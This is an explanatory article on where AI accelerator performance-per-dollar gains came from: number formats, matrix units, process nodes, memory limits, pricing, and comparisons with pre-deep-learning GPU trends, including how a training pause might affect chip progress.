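# Sources of AI Accelerator Performance Gains Beyond Transistor Scaling

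## What performance per dollar means for an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip designed or sold mainly to run neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots, image generators and most other modern AI. The best known are Nvidia's datacenter GPUs (graphics processing units, descendants of chips for video games) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI.

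The computation that a dollar buys on these chips has grown quickly. After inflation, Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, but Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip, explain part of that gain. The rest came from changes in how chips do arithmetic, store numbers, reach memory and exchange data. These figures leave out further gains from better software. AI companies buy a large share of these chips, and it is unclear how much of the progress would continue without their purchases.

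### Arithmetic and silicon

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a large grid of stored numbers (the weights) and passes the result on. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls this operation, matrix multiplication, a "fundamental building block" of neural networks, and AI chips are designed around it. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a TPU in *How to Think About TPUs* as basically a core for multiplying matrices with a stack of fast memory attached.

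To produce one number of the output, the chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. Each such step is called a multiply-accumulate and by convention counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP), one multiplication and one addition. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 108 processing blocks, each of which can do 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per tick of a 1.41 GHz clock. Its peak speed is therefore 108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or the 312 trillion FLOP/s that Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists.

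Factories make chips by printing circuits onto silicon wafers, usually 30 centimetres across, and cutting each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Some dies are defective, and the yield is the share that work. A packaged chip may hold several dies. Nvidia's B200 has two for computation, each about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest die that current lithography machines can print.

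A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller nodes generally give faster transistors that use less power. Nodes are named in nanometres, but a name like "4 nm" is best treated as a label. Since roughly the 22 and 28 nm generation, the number has not matched any physical dimension on the chip, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. Designers design each chip for the rules of one node. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

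A number format is the way a chip stores a number in bits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8, and Nvidia's NVFP4 uses 4. Formats with fewer bits are less precise, but they need less memory and smaller circuits. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations per second.

### Four measures that people confuse

A chip's specification sheet lists its peak FLOP/s, which depends heavily on the number format. For its newest GPU, Rubin, Nvidia lists 130 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, 4,000 trillion in FP16, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and up to 50,000 trillion in NVFP4, nearly 400 times the FP32 figure. The NVFP4 figure also assumes structured sparsity, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Real workloads achieve only part of the peak, and that share is called utilization. Nvidia's H100 and B200 usually reach 80 to 85% of their peaks and TPUs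 get closer to 95%, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. Utilization is lower over whole training runs, for which Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave a range of 20 to 70%.

FLOP/s per dollar, or price-performance, is a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its purchase price. A slower chip can have better price-performance. In a hypothetical comparison from Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a $100 chip does on average 60% of the work of a $200 chip, so it does 20% more work per dollar. The number format matters here too. In 2023, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the best FP32 price-performance in Epoch AI's data, while Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better with 4-bit integers.

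Published growth rates for performance per dollar differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's overview reports a doubling about every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s. Epoch AI also finds that performance for the average dollar spent since 2023 has doubled every 1.7 years. That second series weights each chip by the money spent on it, so it jumps when buyers switch to a new generation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled. It also multiplies each operation by the number of bits, so a chip that doubled its FLOP/s by halving its number length would show no gain.

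FLOP/s per watt measures energy efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles about every 2.7 years on leading chips. The B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase-price figures leave out electricity. They also leave out cooling and buildings. Electricity for the chip alone adds modestly to the cost. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $3,500 at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, or around a tenth of the price of a B200. Efficiency matters more at a site with a fixed power supply, where it limits the total computation the site can do.

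Buyers care about useful work per dollar, meaning the training runs finished or tokens (words and pieces of words) generated for the money. It can change independently of the other three measures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B model, for instance, splits part of its work into blocks 64 numbers wide, while Google's recent TPUs multiply in grids of 256 by 256. A TPU running that model fills the unused space with zeros, which wastes much of its arithmetic without changing its peak FLOP/s. Nvidia advertises one-tenth the cost per million tokens for a rack of Rubin chips compared with its previous generation, but this vendor figure covers only one model and one length of prompt and answer.

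Prices for AI services have fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (MIT, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. That decline reflects better algorithms and economic forces as well as hardware, so it cannot be used to measure progress in chips.

### When memory sets the speed

The most common reason an AI chip does less useful work than its peak FLOP/s would allow is that it cannot fetch numbers as fast as it can multiply them.

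An 8,192 × 8,192 layer has about 67 million weights, which take up 134 million bytes at two bytes each. To process one token, an H100 has to read all of them from its memory, which takes 40 microseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic is 67 million multiply-accumulates, or 134 million FLOP, and takes 0.14 microseconds at 989 trillion FLOP/s. The arithmetic circuits are therefore busy for about a third of one percent of the time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would nearly halve the processing time, while doubling its FLOP/s would barely change it.

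If 300 users each need a token at the same moment, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to all 300 tokens. Reading still takes about 40 microseconds and the arithmetic now takes 41, so the chip produces 300 tokens in roughly the time it took to produce one.

The general rule compares two ratios. The first belongs to the task: its operations divided by the bytes it moves, known as arithmetic intensity. For B tokens passing through a layer of D × F two-byte weights, it is

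2BDF ÷ (2DF + 2BD + 2BF),

which is close to B as long as B is much smaller than D and F. The second ratio belongs to the chip: peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. If the task's ratio is the lower one, memory sets the speed. Dividing the published specifications gives the number of tokens a chip must process together before its arithmetic becomes the limit.

| Chip and format | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | FLOP per byte | Tokens needed |
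|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, FP16 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | 139 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 | 208 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 456 |

(In FP8 each weight is one byte instead of two, which halves the number of tokens needed for a given ratio.)

The threshold has tended to rise because arithmetic throughput has grown faster than memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every four years.

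Training and processing long prompts involve thousands of tokens at once and usually clear the threshold. Generating an answer has more trouble clearing it because a model normally produces each user's text one token at a time. An operator can process more tokens at once by serving more users together, but only until the replies become too slow. So a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory may be worth nearly twice as much to someone training a model but hardly more to someone running a chatbot. The same comparison applies to the links between chips, with network bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth.

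### Production cost, design cost and selling price

"The cost of a chip" can mean three different sums. One is production cost, which is the cost of making one more chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates this cost for the B200 at around $6,400. The estimate includes the dies, memory, packaging, losses from faulty packages and the parts of the finished module, but excludes research, software and networking.

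Design cost is fixed. The company pays it before selling the first chip, and it is the same for a thousand chips or a million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's spending on its modern GPU designs above $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. That is $2,000 a chip if spread over 5 million chips, roughly the number of Blackwell units (the B200's generation) in Epoch AI's cost model. Over 500,000 chips it would be $20,000 a chip, three times the production cost. Manufacturers also have fixed costs, since a chip factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

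Price-performance uses a chip's selling price, which is whatever buyers will pay, reportedly $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200. This makes it an imperfect measure of technology, because a discount raises it without any improvement to the chip. It can also distort comparisons between companies. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but some of that gap is Nvidia's profit, because the TPU figure uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners while the Nvidia figure uses the price to customers.

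### Three ways AI demand could change

Spending on the accelerators that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Three departures from that trend affect chip progress in different ways.

In a training halt, companies stop training new frontier models, whether by law, by treaty or by choice, but keep selling access to existing ones. Demand for chips to run models continues and may keep growing. Demand for the largest training clusters disappears, along with the experiments that AI laboratories run on them.

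In a collapse, demand for AI falls sharply, for both training and use. If spending returned to its early 2023 level, it would drop by about 94%, to some $15 billion a year. A $10 billion design programme would then equal about two-thirds of a year's spending, compared with about 4% before the drop.

If demand plateaued at $60 billion a quarter, buyers would still spend $240 billion a year, enough to pay for new designs many times over. New factories would be more vulnerable, because companies build them mostly in expectation of growth.

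A fall in chip companies' share prices is not a change in their chips' performance per dollar. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reported that chip stocks slumped from record highs in June 2026 while demand for AI was still growing.

The training halt matters most for the debate over pausing AI development. Some people oppose a pause because chips would keep improving during it, and developers could leap ahead once it ended. They call this a hardware overhang. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. One of his explanations is that pausing a technology also cuts demand for its inputs. AI is a major market for GPUs and, he wrote, the only market for TPUs, so a pause should slow progress in both. *Against Argument from Overhang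 Risk* adds that chipmakers might well cut research and capacity if their largest customers bought less, since they expanded cautiously enough during the boom to leave a shortage. The shortage is weak evidence for that, because limited capacity for advanced packaging was also holding back supply. And if people keep using AI more every year, a halt in training alone might barely reduce chip sales. A halt would probably slow some chip improvements more than others.

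### Four questions to ask of each improvement

An improvement is AI-dependent if it would slow without AI demand because its funding, customers or testing come mainly from the AI industry.

1. Who buys it apart from AI companies? Heninger's closest thing to an overhang was the land speed record, which stood still for most of the period from 1939 to 1963 and then shot up when drivers put jet engines in cars. Aircraft makers had paid for the engines, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market. An improvement that phone makers or scientific laboratories would also fund is in a similar position.

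2. Is the design work already finished? Google deployed successive TPU generations 15 to 27 months apart, and Rubin is already in full production. Chips that are nearly ready when demand falls could still reach the market if someone pays to make them, so a slowdown might take a year or two to show.

3. Does it need large AI runs to test? An engineer can measure memory bandwidth on a single chip in a laboratory. Measuring how a network holds up under load takes thousands of chips, and finding out whether a shorter number format spoils the training of a large model means training one.

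4. Does the gain remain if the work stops? A circuit layout that works today will work in ten years, so ending the research stops further gains without undoing old ones. Software is less durable. Engineers have to retune it for new models and new chips, and a model that suits one accelerator can run badly on the next. A low price is the least secure of all, because it lasts only as long as the seller is willing to offer it.

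## Where Nvidia's gains from 2012 to 2026 came from

The best-known account of why Nvidia's chips got faster comes from Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, plotted the peak speeds of seven Nvidia chips. The K20X, from 2012, does 3.94 trillion operations per second. The H100, from 2022, does 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. He split that gain into four factors:

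- Number formats gave a factor of 16. The K20X ran neural networks in FP32, and the H100 can run them in 8 bits.
- Complex instructions gave 12.5. This is his term for what matrix units do: one instruction starts 128 operations instead of two, so the chip spends less energy per operation on fetching and decoding instructions.
- Process nodes, from 28 nm to 5 nm, gave 2.5.
- Structured sparsity gave 2.

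Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the list to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format. Number formats now contribute a factor of 32 and process a factor of 3. Die size adds a new factor of 2 because the B200 contains two full-size dies. The product of all the factors on the list is 4,800, which he rounds to 5,000.

Each factor's share of the gain is ln(factor) ÷ ln(product). The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply, and logarithms turn their product into a sum. A doubling therefore counts the same whichever factor it comes from.

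| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

Both versions attribute 13% of the gains to smaller transistors. These numbers do not support the conclusion that Nvidia's chips would have improved almost as fast without advances in manufacturing.

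### How Dally got the factors

Dally said in his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk (2026) at the National University of Singapore that he measures the process factor by performance per watt. He found a threefold gain from 28 nm to 4 nm, less than the sevenfold gain the node names suggest. He added that the metal pitch, the spacing of the wires on the chip, had shrunk by a factor of slightly less than three.

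He bases his estimate of the gain from number formats on the energy of a multiplication, which grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 16 therefore cuts the energy by a factor of four, as does going from 16 to 8. He described the last step, to 4 bits, as almost another factor of four, but his total of 32 implies only a factor of two. The B200's peak speed also doubles when going from 8 bits to 4.

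The 12.5x gain credited to complex instructions appears to have been calculated by dividing the total gain of 1,000x by the other three factors, which gives exactly 12.5. The energy figures on his slides instead imply a saving of about 18x.

The list mixes energy savings with increases in peak speed. Without die size, the B200's factors multiply to 2,400. If all of them were energy savings, the B200 would do 2,400 times as much work per watt as the K20X, but the efficiency gain in Dally's slides is 1,250 times. The B200 got some of its speed by drawing more power.

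The list gives a fair idea of which changes were big, but the percentages in the table are less precise than they look.

### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the idea that the company's chips reliably improve at roughly this pace. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's write-up of Dally's keynote, credits IEEE Spectrum with the name. A 2020 Wall Street Journal column, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, made it more widely known. The column used data from Dally and defined the law as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years.

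Nvidia's later versions show much faster growth. In 2024 the company presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates this as 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. According to the paper, the comparison is flawed because it uses only five chips or generations and changes the number format along the way. The P100 figure is for FP16, and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. In FP16 without sparsity, the B200 does about 2,250 trillion operations per second, or 118 times the P100's speed. That is still a gain of 82% a year, but Nvidia's 1,000-fold figure is nearly nine times as large.

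This objection is stronger against forecasts than against the historical record. If a model gives equally good answers in 4 bits, its operator does get the extra speed. But going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

### What the 1,000-fold figure leaves out

Dally's chart also mixes number formats. Its vertical axis is labelled as 8-bit integer operations, but the specifications in an earlier talk, *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022), show that the K20X's figure is for FP32 and the V100's is for FP16. The A100's figure of 1,248 trillion operations per second is for 8-bit integers with sparsity, which is twice its speed without sparsity.

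The chart is also limited to the arithmetic done in inference, the use of a finished model. The K20X could read 250 billion bytes per second from memory, and the H100 can read 3,350 billion, about 13 times as many. Weights in 8 bits take a quarter of the space of weights in FP32, so the H100 can read about 54 times as many weights per second. A chatbot with few users at a time is usually limited by memory speed, so it would run something like 54 times as fast, far short of 1,000.

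Dally's breakdown also leaves out price and packaging, which matter most for the factor of 2 he assigns to die size. What Nvidia calls one GPU is really two dies, and he told the Singapore audience, "We kind of cheated a little bit." Two dies take about twice as much silicon, plus packaging that connects them at 10 trillion bytes per second, so this doubling of performance per chip probably adds little performance per dollar.

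### Why the process share is larger than 13%

According to published specifications, the K20X has about 7.1 billion transistors on a die of roughly 560 square millimetres, or 12.7 million per square millimetre. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. Transistor density therefore rose about 7.8-fold, three times the gain that Dally attributes to the manufacturing process.

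These numbers are compatible because Dally's factor of 2.5 is a saving in energy, while density depends on area. If wire spacing shrinks by a factor of almost three in both directions, almost nine times as much circuitry fits in the same space.

If factories had stopped improving at 28 nm, a die of the H100's size would be only about 130 times as fast as the K20X, even at the H100's clock speed. This is well below the 400-fold gain that Dally's other three factors seem to imply (his 1,000 divided by 2.5). At the K20X's density, the H100's transistors would cover about 6,300 square millimetres, more than seven times the largest die that lithography machines can print, so one die of the H100's size would hold about an eighth of the circuitry.

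Nvidia could have spread the design over eight dies on an old process. The buyer would have paid for eight dies' worth of silicon, though at lower wafer prices, and the chip would have drawn about 1,750 watts instead of 700, by Dally's energy factor of 2.5. That factor is a reasonable measure of the better process's value to a data centre with a fixed power supply, but 7.8 is closer for price-performance, where silicon area matters. Using 7.8 instead of 2.5 raises the process share of the 1,000-fold gain from 13% to about 30%.

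The shares also depend on how the gain is divided. Starting with ordinary FP32 arithmetic, outside the matrix units, and adding the other changes one at a time can give the same total. The H100's speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware data and Dally's slides. TF32 is a 19-bit format that Nvidia's matrix units use in place of FP32.

| Step | Trillion operations per second | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
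| K20X to H100, ordinary FP32 on both | 3.9 to 67 | 17 | 41% |
| Ordinary FP32 to TF32 in matrix units | 67 to 490 | 7.3 | 29% |
| TF32 to FP8 | 490 to 2,000 | 4 | 20% |
| Add sparsity | 2,000 to 4,000 | 2 | 10% |

Now formats account for 20% of the gain instead of 40%, and the largest share comes from a step that involves no new format and no matrix units. Process improvement doesn't explain all of that step, because the H100 also has a bigger die and draws more than twice the power. Still, much of the gain came from more and faster ordinary circuits.

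Matrix units take up a lot of transistors, so they were worth much more on a chip with 80 billion transistors than they would have been on one with 7 billion. The extra transistors, in turn, would have done far less as ordinary FP32 circuits. Because the two changes multiply each other's value, any division of the credit is partly a choice, and neither table is the correct one. Dally is also not a neutral judge of the split, because he leads the research group that Merritt credits with helping to deliver the gain, while outside factories supply the process.

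For these reasons, the 13% figure is a limited guide to future gains. It comes from a decade in which transistor density rose almost eightfold and designers could use the extra transistors for whatever AI customers wanted. Setting the process term to 1 and keeping Dally's other factors the same would therefore not be enough to estimate the gains in a decade without extra transistors.

### Growth per chip and growth per dollar

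Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted exponential curves to their peak speed, memory, power and launch price. They did this with a linear regression of the logarithm of each measure on time. If the slope is β, the annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β.

They keep each number format separate and use the matrix units' speed for chips that have them. A package with two dies counts as one GPU, as in Dally's comparison.

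| FP16 and price, all datacenter GPUs | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Peak FP16 speed per chip | 62.3% |
| Launch price | 14.8% |
| Peak FP16 speed per dollar | 40.8% |
| Peak FP16 speed per dollar, with sparsity | 49.7% |

Over ten years, growth of 62.3% a year multiplies performance per chip by about 127, and growth of 40.8% a year multiplies performance per dollar by about 31. Much of the gap between 127 and 1,000 comes from number formats below 16 bits and from sparsity. Performance per dollar grew less than performance per chip because rising prices offset about three-quarters of the per-chip gain.

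The prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia usually gives no official retail price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, and the price trend fits those loosely (R² = 0.54). For the top chip of each year, prices rose faster, at 22.7% a year. The prices aren't adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the growth in performance per dollar somewhat higher.

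The FP16 series also changes format in 2016. Nvidia's datacenter GPUs had no FP16 hardware before then, so the study uses FP32 speed for older chips. This fairly reflects what a buyer could get, but the arrival of FP16 adds a one-time doubling. Spread over 18 years, that doubling accounts for roughly 6 percentage points of the 62.3% annual growth.

Epoch AI reports much slower growth in 16-bit performance per chip, 36% a year, partly because its data include consumer graphics cards, small low-power accelerators and chips from many other companies. Every chip in the data affects the trend, no matter how few were sold.

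The growth rate also depends on what counts as FP16 speed. Epoch AI has one series for ordinary 16-bit circuits and another for matrix units. The P100, from 2016, had no matrix units and did 21 trillion FLOP/s on ordinary circuits. The H100 does 130 trillion on ordinary circuits and 990 trillion on matrix units. Growth from the P100 to the H100 is about 33% a year if both are measured on ordinary circuits, and about 82% a year if the H100 is measured on its matrix units. The two series are not fully separate, since Epoch AI lists the B200's matrix speed in both.

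The pooled series is the better guide for AI buyers because they use the matrix units and because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the same die. Epoch AI's lower figure is closer to what buyers would have seen if chips had never gained matrix units, but even for that it is only a rough guide because it covers a mixture of products.

The estimates of growth in performance per dollar are much closer. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their rate of 41% a year at 16 bits with Epoch AI's 30%. At 32 bits, the rates are 31% and 30%. One likely reason is that Nvidia charged more for the chips with the largest gains, and so kept part of the benefit for itself.

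Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute this progress mainly to AI's demand for computing, though their data only describe trends and cannot establish the cause. They doubt the trends will continue, because shorter number formats and multiple dies may soon bring diminishing returns. Dally was more hopeful in 2024, expecting another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and data movement.

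### From the B200 to Rubin

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, is a good test of that disagreement because the size of its gain depends heavily on the number format. The Rubin figures below come from Nvidia's specification page. The B200 figures are for the version in Nvidia's GB200 racks. Nvidia also sells a slightly slower version.

| Format | B200 (trillion FLOP/s) | Rubin (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
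| 4-bit, with sparsity | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 |
| FP16 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 |

Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain for inference and a 3.5-fold gain for training with Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The fivefold figure divides Rubin's speed with sparsity by the B200's speed without it. When sparsity is treated the same way for both chips, the gain is 2.5-fold. However, Rubin can turn some intermediate results into sparse form while a model is running, so its sparse speed may be easier to reach than that of earlier chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists Nvidia's claimed gains over the more recent GB300 as 1.6-fold to fivefold, a range too wide to be useful until the buyer picks a number format.

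The 3.5 at 4 bits breaks down into three parts. Nvidia states that Rubin's Tensor Cores do twice as much work per tick of the clock, because they take in twice as much data along one dimension of the matrices. That leaves a factor of 1.75. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the processing blocks that contain the Tensor Cores, while Blackwell chips ship with about 150 active ones, so their number rose by about 1.5. The remaining factor, a little under 1.2, must come from a faster clock:

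2 × 1.5 × 1.17 ≈ 3.5

Nvidia lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, less than half the 8,750 trillion it would reach if the wider Tensor Cores also worked at 16 bits. The doubling evidently applies only to the shorter formats, and FP16 gains only from the extra multiprocessors and the faster clock. Those should give a 1.75-fold increase, so the listed 1.6-fold increase is a little low, perhaps because of rounding or a lower clock speed in that format.

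Rubin has 336 billion transistors, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that it uses TSMC's 3 nm process. The B200 has 208 billion on a 4 nm process. Rubin therefore has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200, and its FP16 throughput is higher by the same factor. Per transistor, Rubin is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits and about twice as fast at 4 bits.

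A trend line based on FP16 will now understate the newest chips' AI performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave out 8-bit and 4-bit formats because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. They note one exception, the B300 from 2025, whose 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed. Another is Rubin, whose FP8 speed is more than four times its FP16 speed.

The choice of measure matters more every year. Rubin is about 12,700 times as fast as the K20X by Dally's method, which takes the fastest number on the specification sheet. In ordinary FP32, Rubin does 130 trillion FLOP/s, which is 33 times as many as the K20X.

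Nvidia has not announced a price for Rubin, so any estimate of its performance per dollar depends on an assumed price. Data from Del Sozzo and colleagues imply a launch price of about $45,000 for the B200, somewhat above the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang mentioned. If prices of top chips kept rising at 22.7% a year for two years, Rubin would cost about $68,000. The table also includes a case with no price rise and one in which the price doubles.

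| Chip and assumed price | 4-bit, billion FLOP/s per dollar | Gain over B200 | FP16, billion FLOP/s per dollar | Gain over B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, $45,000 | 222 | – | 56 | – |
| Rubin, $45,000 | 778 | 3.5 | 89 | 1.6 |
| Rubin, $68,000 | 515 | 2.3 | 59 | 1.1 |
| Rubin, $90,000 | 389 | 1.8 | 44 | 0.8 |

In the middle case, a company that can run its models in 4 bits gets more than twice as much arithmetic per dollar, while one that needs 16 bits gets almost no more. Outside AI, many scientific programs use ordinary FP32, which is about 1.4 times as fast on Rubin as on the GB200's version of the chip. At $68,000, buyers running those programs would get slightly less performance per dollar than with the older chip.

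## Graphics chips before deep learning as a baseline

GPUs improved quickly long before AI companies bought them in large numbers. Gamers paid for most of that development, and scientists were a much smaller market. Those years give a rough idea of how much progress would continue if AI companies stopped buying GPUs.

### Two estimates of the old rate

In a 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two datasets and removed duplicates and chips from before 2006, whose speed figures it could not verify. That left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI divided each GPU's peak FP32 speed by its price, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the result over time. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), which is growth of about 33% a year.

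Performance per dollar rose almost as fast as speed. Speed across the same set of GPUs doubled every 2.31 years, or grew 35% a year. This implies that prices rose by only about 2% a year, compared with 14.8% for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, found much slower progress than Epoch AI did. Its preferred estimate is that the price of FP32 computation falls tenfold every 17 years, while a tenfold improvement takes about eight years in Epoch AI's data.

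Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cards. Epoch AI fitted its trend to all 470 GPUs, while AI Impacts tracked only the cheapest computation on sale at a given time. When Epoch AI restricted its data in a similar way, to the 57 GPUs with the best price-performance in their month, price-performance took 9.8 years to improve tenfold. AI Impacts' figure for release prices is 12.5 years, so the remaining gap is fairly small.

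The 17-year figure uses street prices from 2011 to early 2020, which include discounts on old cards. In March 2011 the best deal was AMD's Radeon HD 5850 at $185, down from $259 at release. Starting the trend from a discounted card leaves less room for improvement. The later start also matters a little, since release prices from 2011 onwards give 13.5 years. Cryptocurrency miners drove up prices in 2017, but this barely affected the figure, since stopping the series in 2016 still gives 16 years.

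The AI Impacts data also end a few months too early to include Nvidia's RTX 3080, which launched at $699 with about 30 trillion FLOP/s. That card beat the best release price per FLOP/s of 2017, which no card on the AI Impacts list had done.

AI Impacts' estimate suits a buyer who always looks for the cheapest computation. Epoch AI's estimate is the better baseline here because Epoch AI, like Del Sozzo and colleagues, fitted its trend to all the GPUs it could price, using launch prices.

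### Ten years at each rate

| FP32 or 16-bit performance per dollar | Gain per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, FP32, street prices, 2011–2020 | 15% | 4-fold |
| AI Impacts, FP32, release prices, 2007–2020 | 20% | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI, FP32, all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 17-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32, datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 31% | 15-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16, datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% | 31-fold |

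After ten years at the baseline rate, a dollar buys 17 times as much computation, or 13 to 22 times across Epoch AI's confidence interval. At 40.8% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16, it buys 31 times as much, which is 1.8 times the baseline result. Reaching that level at the baseline rate would take about two more years.

That is a smaller difference than one might expect from the AI boom. One reason is that the 40.8% average covers 2007 to 2025, which includes many of the same years as the baseline. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the AI years, but it includes just two chips, the P100 and the GB300. The 37-fold gain between them in roughly nine years is about 49% a year, or 55-fold in ten years, more than three times the baseline's ten-year gain.

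Prices are the other reason. Peak FP16 speed per datacenter GPU grew 127-fold per decade, compared with 20-fold for FP32 speed in Epoch AI's older sample, but higher prices offset much of the difference.

At 32 bits, datacenter GPUs did not outpace the baseline, even though Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as FP32. The advantage of the AI-era series comes from 16-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI has also compared GPUs used for machine learning with GPUs in general. Its 2022 study found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable models. Its 2023 study found doubling times of 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and 2.5 years for general ones. Doubling every 2.1 years means growing 39% a year, close to the rate for datacenter GPUs at 16 bits. But the interval around that doubling time runs from 1.6 to 2.9 years, equivalent to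 a gain of 11-fold to 76-fold per decade, and the baseline falls within that range.

Even if the difference is real, it might not reflect faster engineering. The older GPUs in the 2022 machine-learning sample offered middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best value. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories may have put more effort into getting top GPUs.

### Which way the baseline errs

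The most important problem with the baseline is that transistors shrank faster in those years. The chip in Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card from 2006, had 681 million transistors on 484 square millimetres, or 1.4 million per square millimetre. Density rose to 12.7 million per square millimetre in the K20X of 2012 and 98 million in the H100 of 2022. That is growth of about 44% a year in the first six years and 23% a year in the next ten. Demand from gamers would lead to slower progress now than it did then, so the baseline is too high as a forecast. The gap between progress with and without AI demand is probably wider than the gap between 31 and 17.

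FP32 figures cause a different problem, because they exclude matrix units. The H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16-bit matrix arithmetic as at ordinary FP32, so an FP32 comparison leaves out most of the performance AI buyers paid for. In AI Impacts' data, the price of computation fell tenfold every 17 years in FP32, every ten years in FP16 and every five years for FP16 multiply-adds, the operation that Tensor Cores perform. Bergal thought the faster FP16 trend might only reflect FP16 catching up as designers gave it more of the chip, and Epoch AI considered the nine data points behind the multiply-add trend too few to be confident in it.

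Nvidia has put matrix units in gaming cards since 2018, and the baseline also leaves those out. It therefore understates what these cards can do for AI. It is still reasonable for estimating progress without AI demand, because Nvidia added the matrix units for AI.

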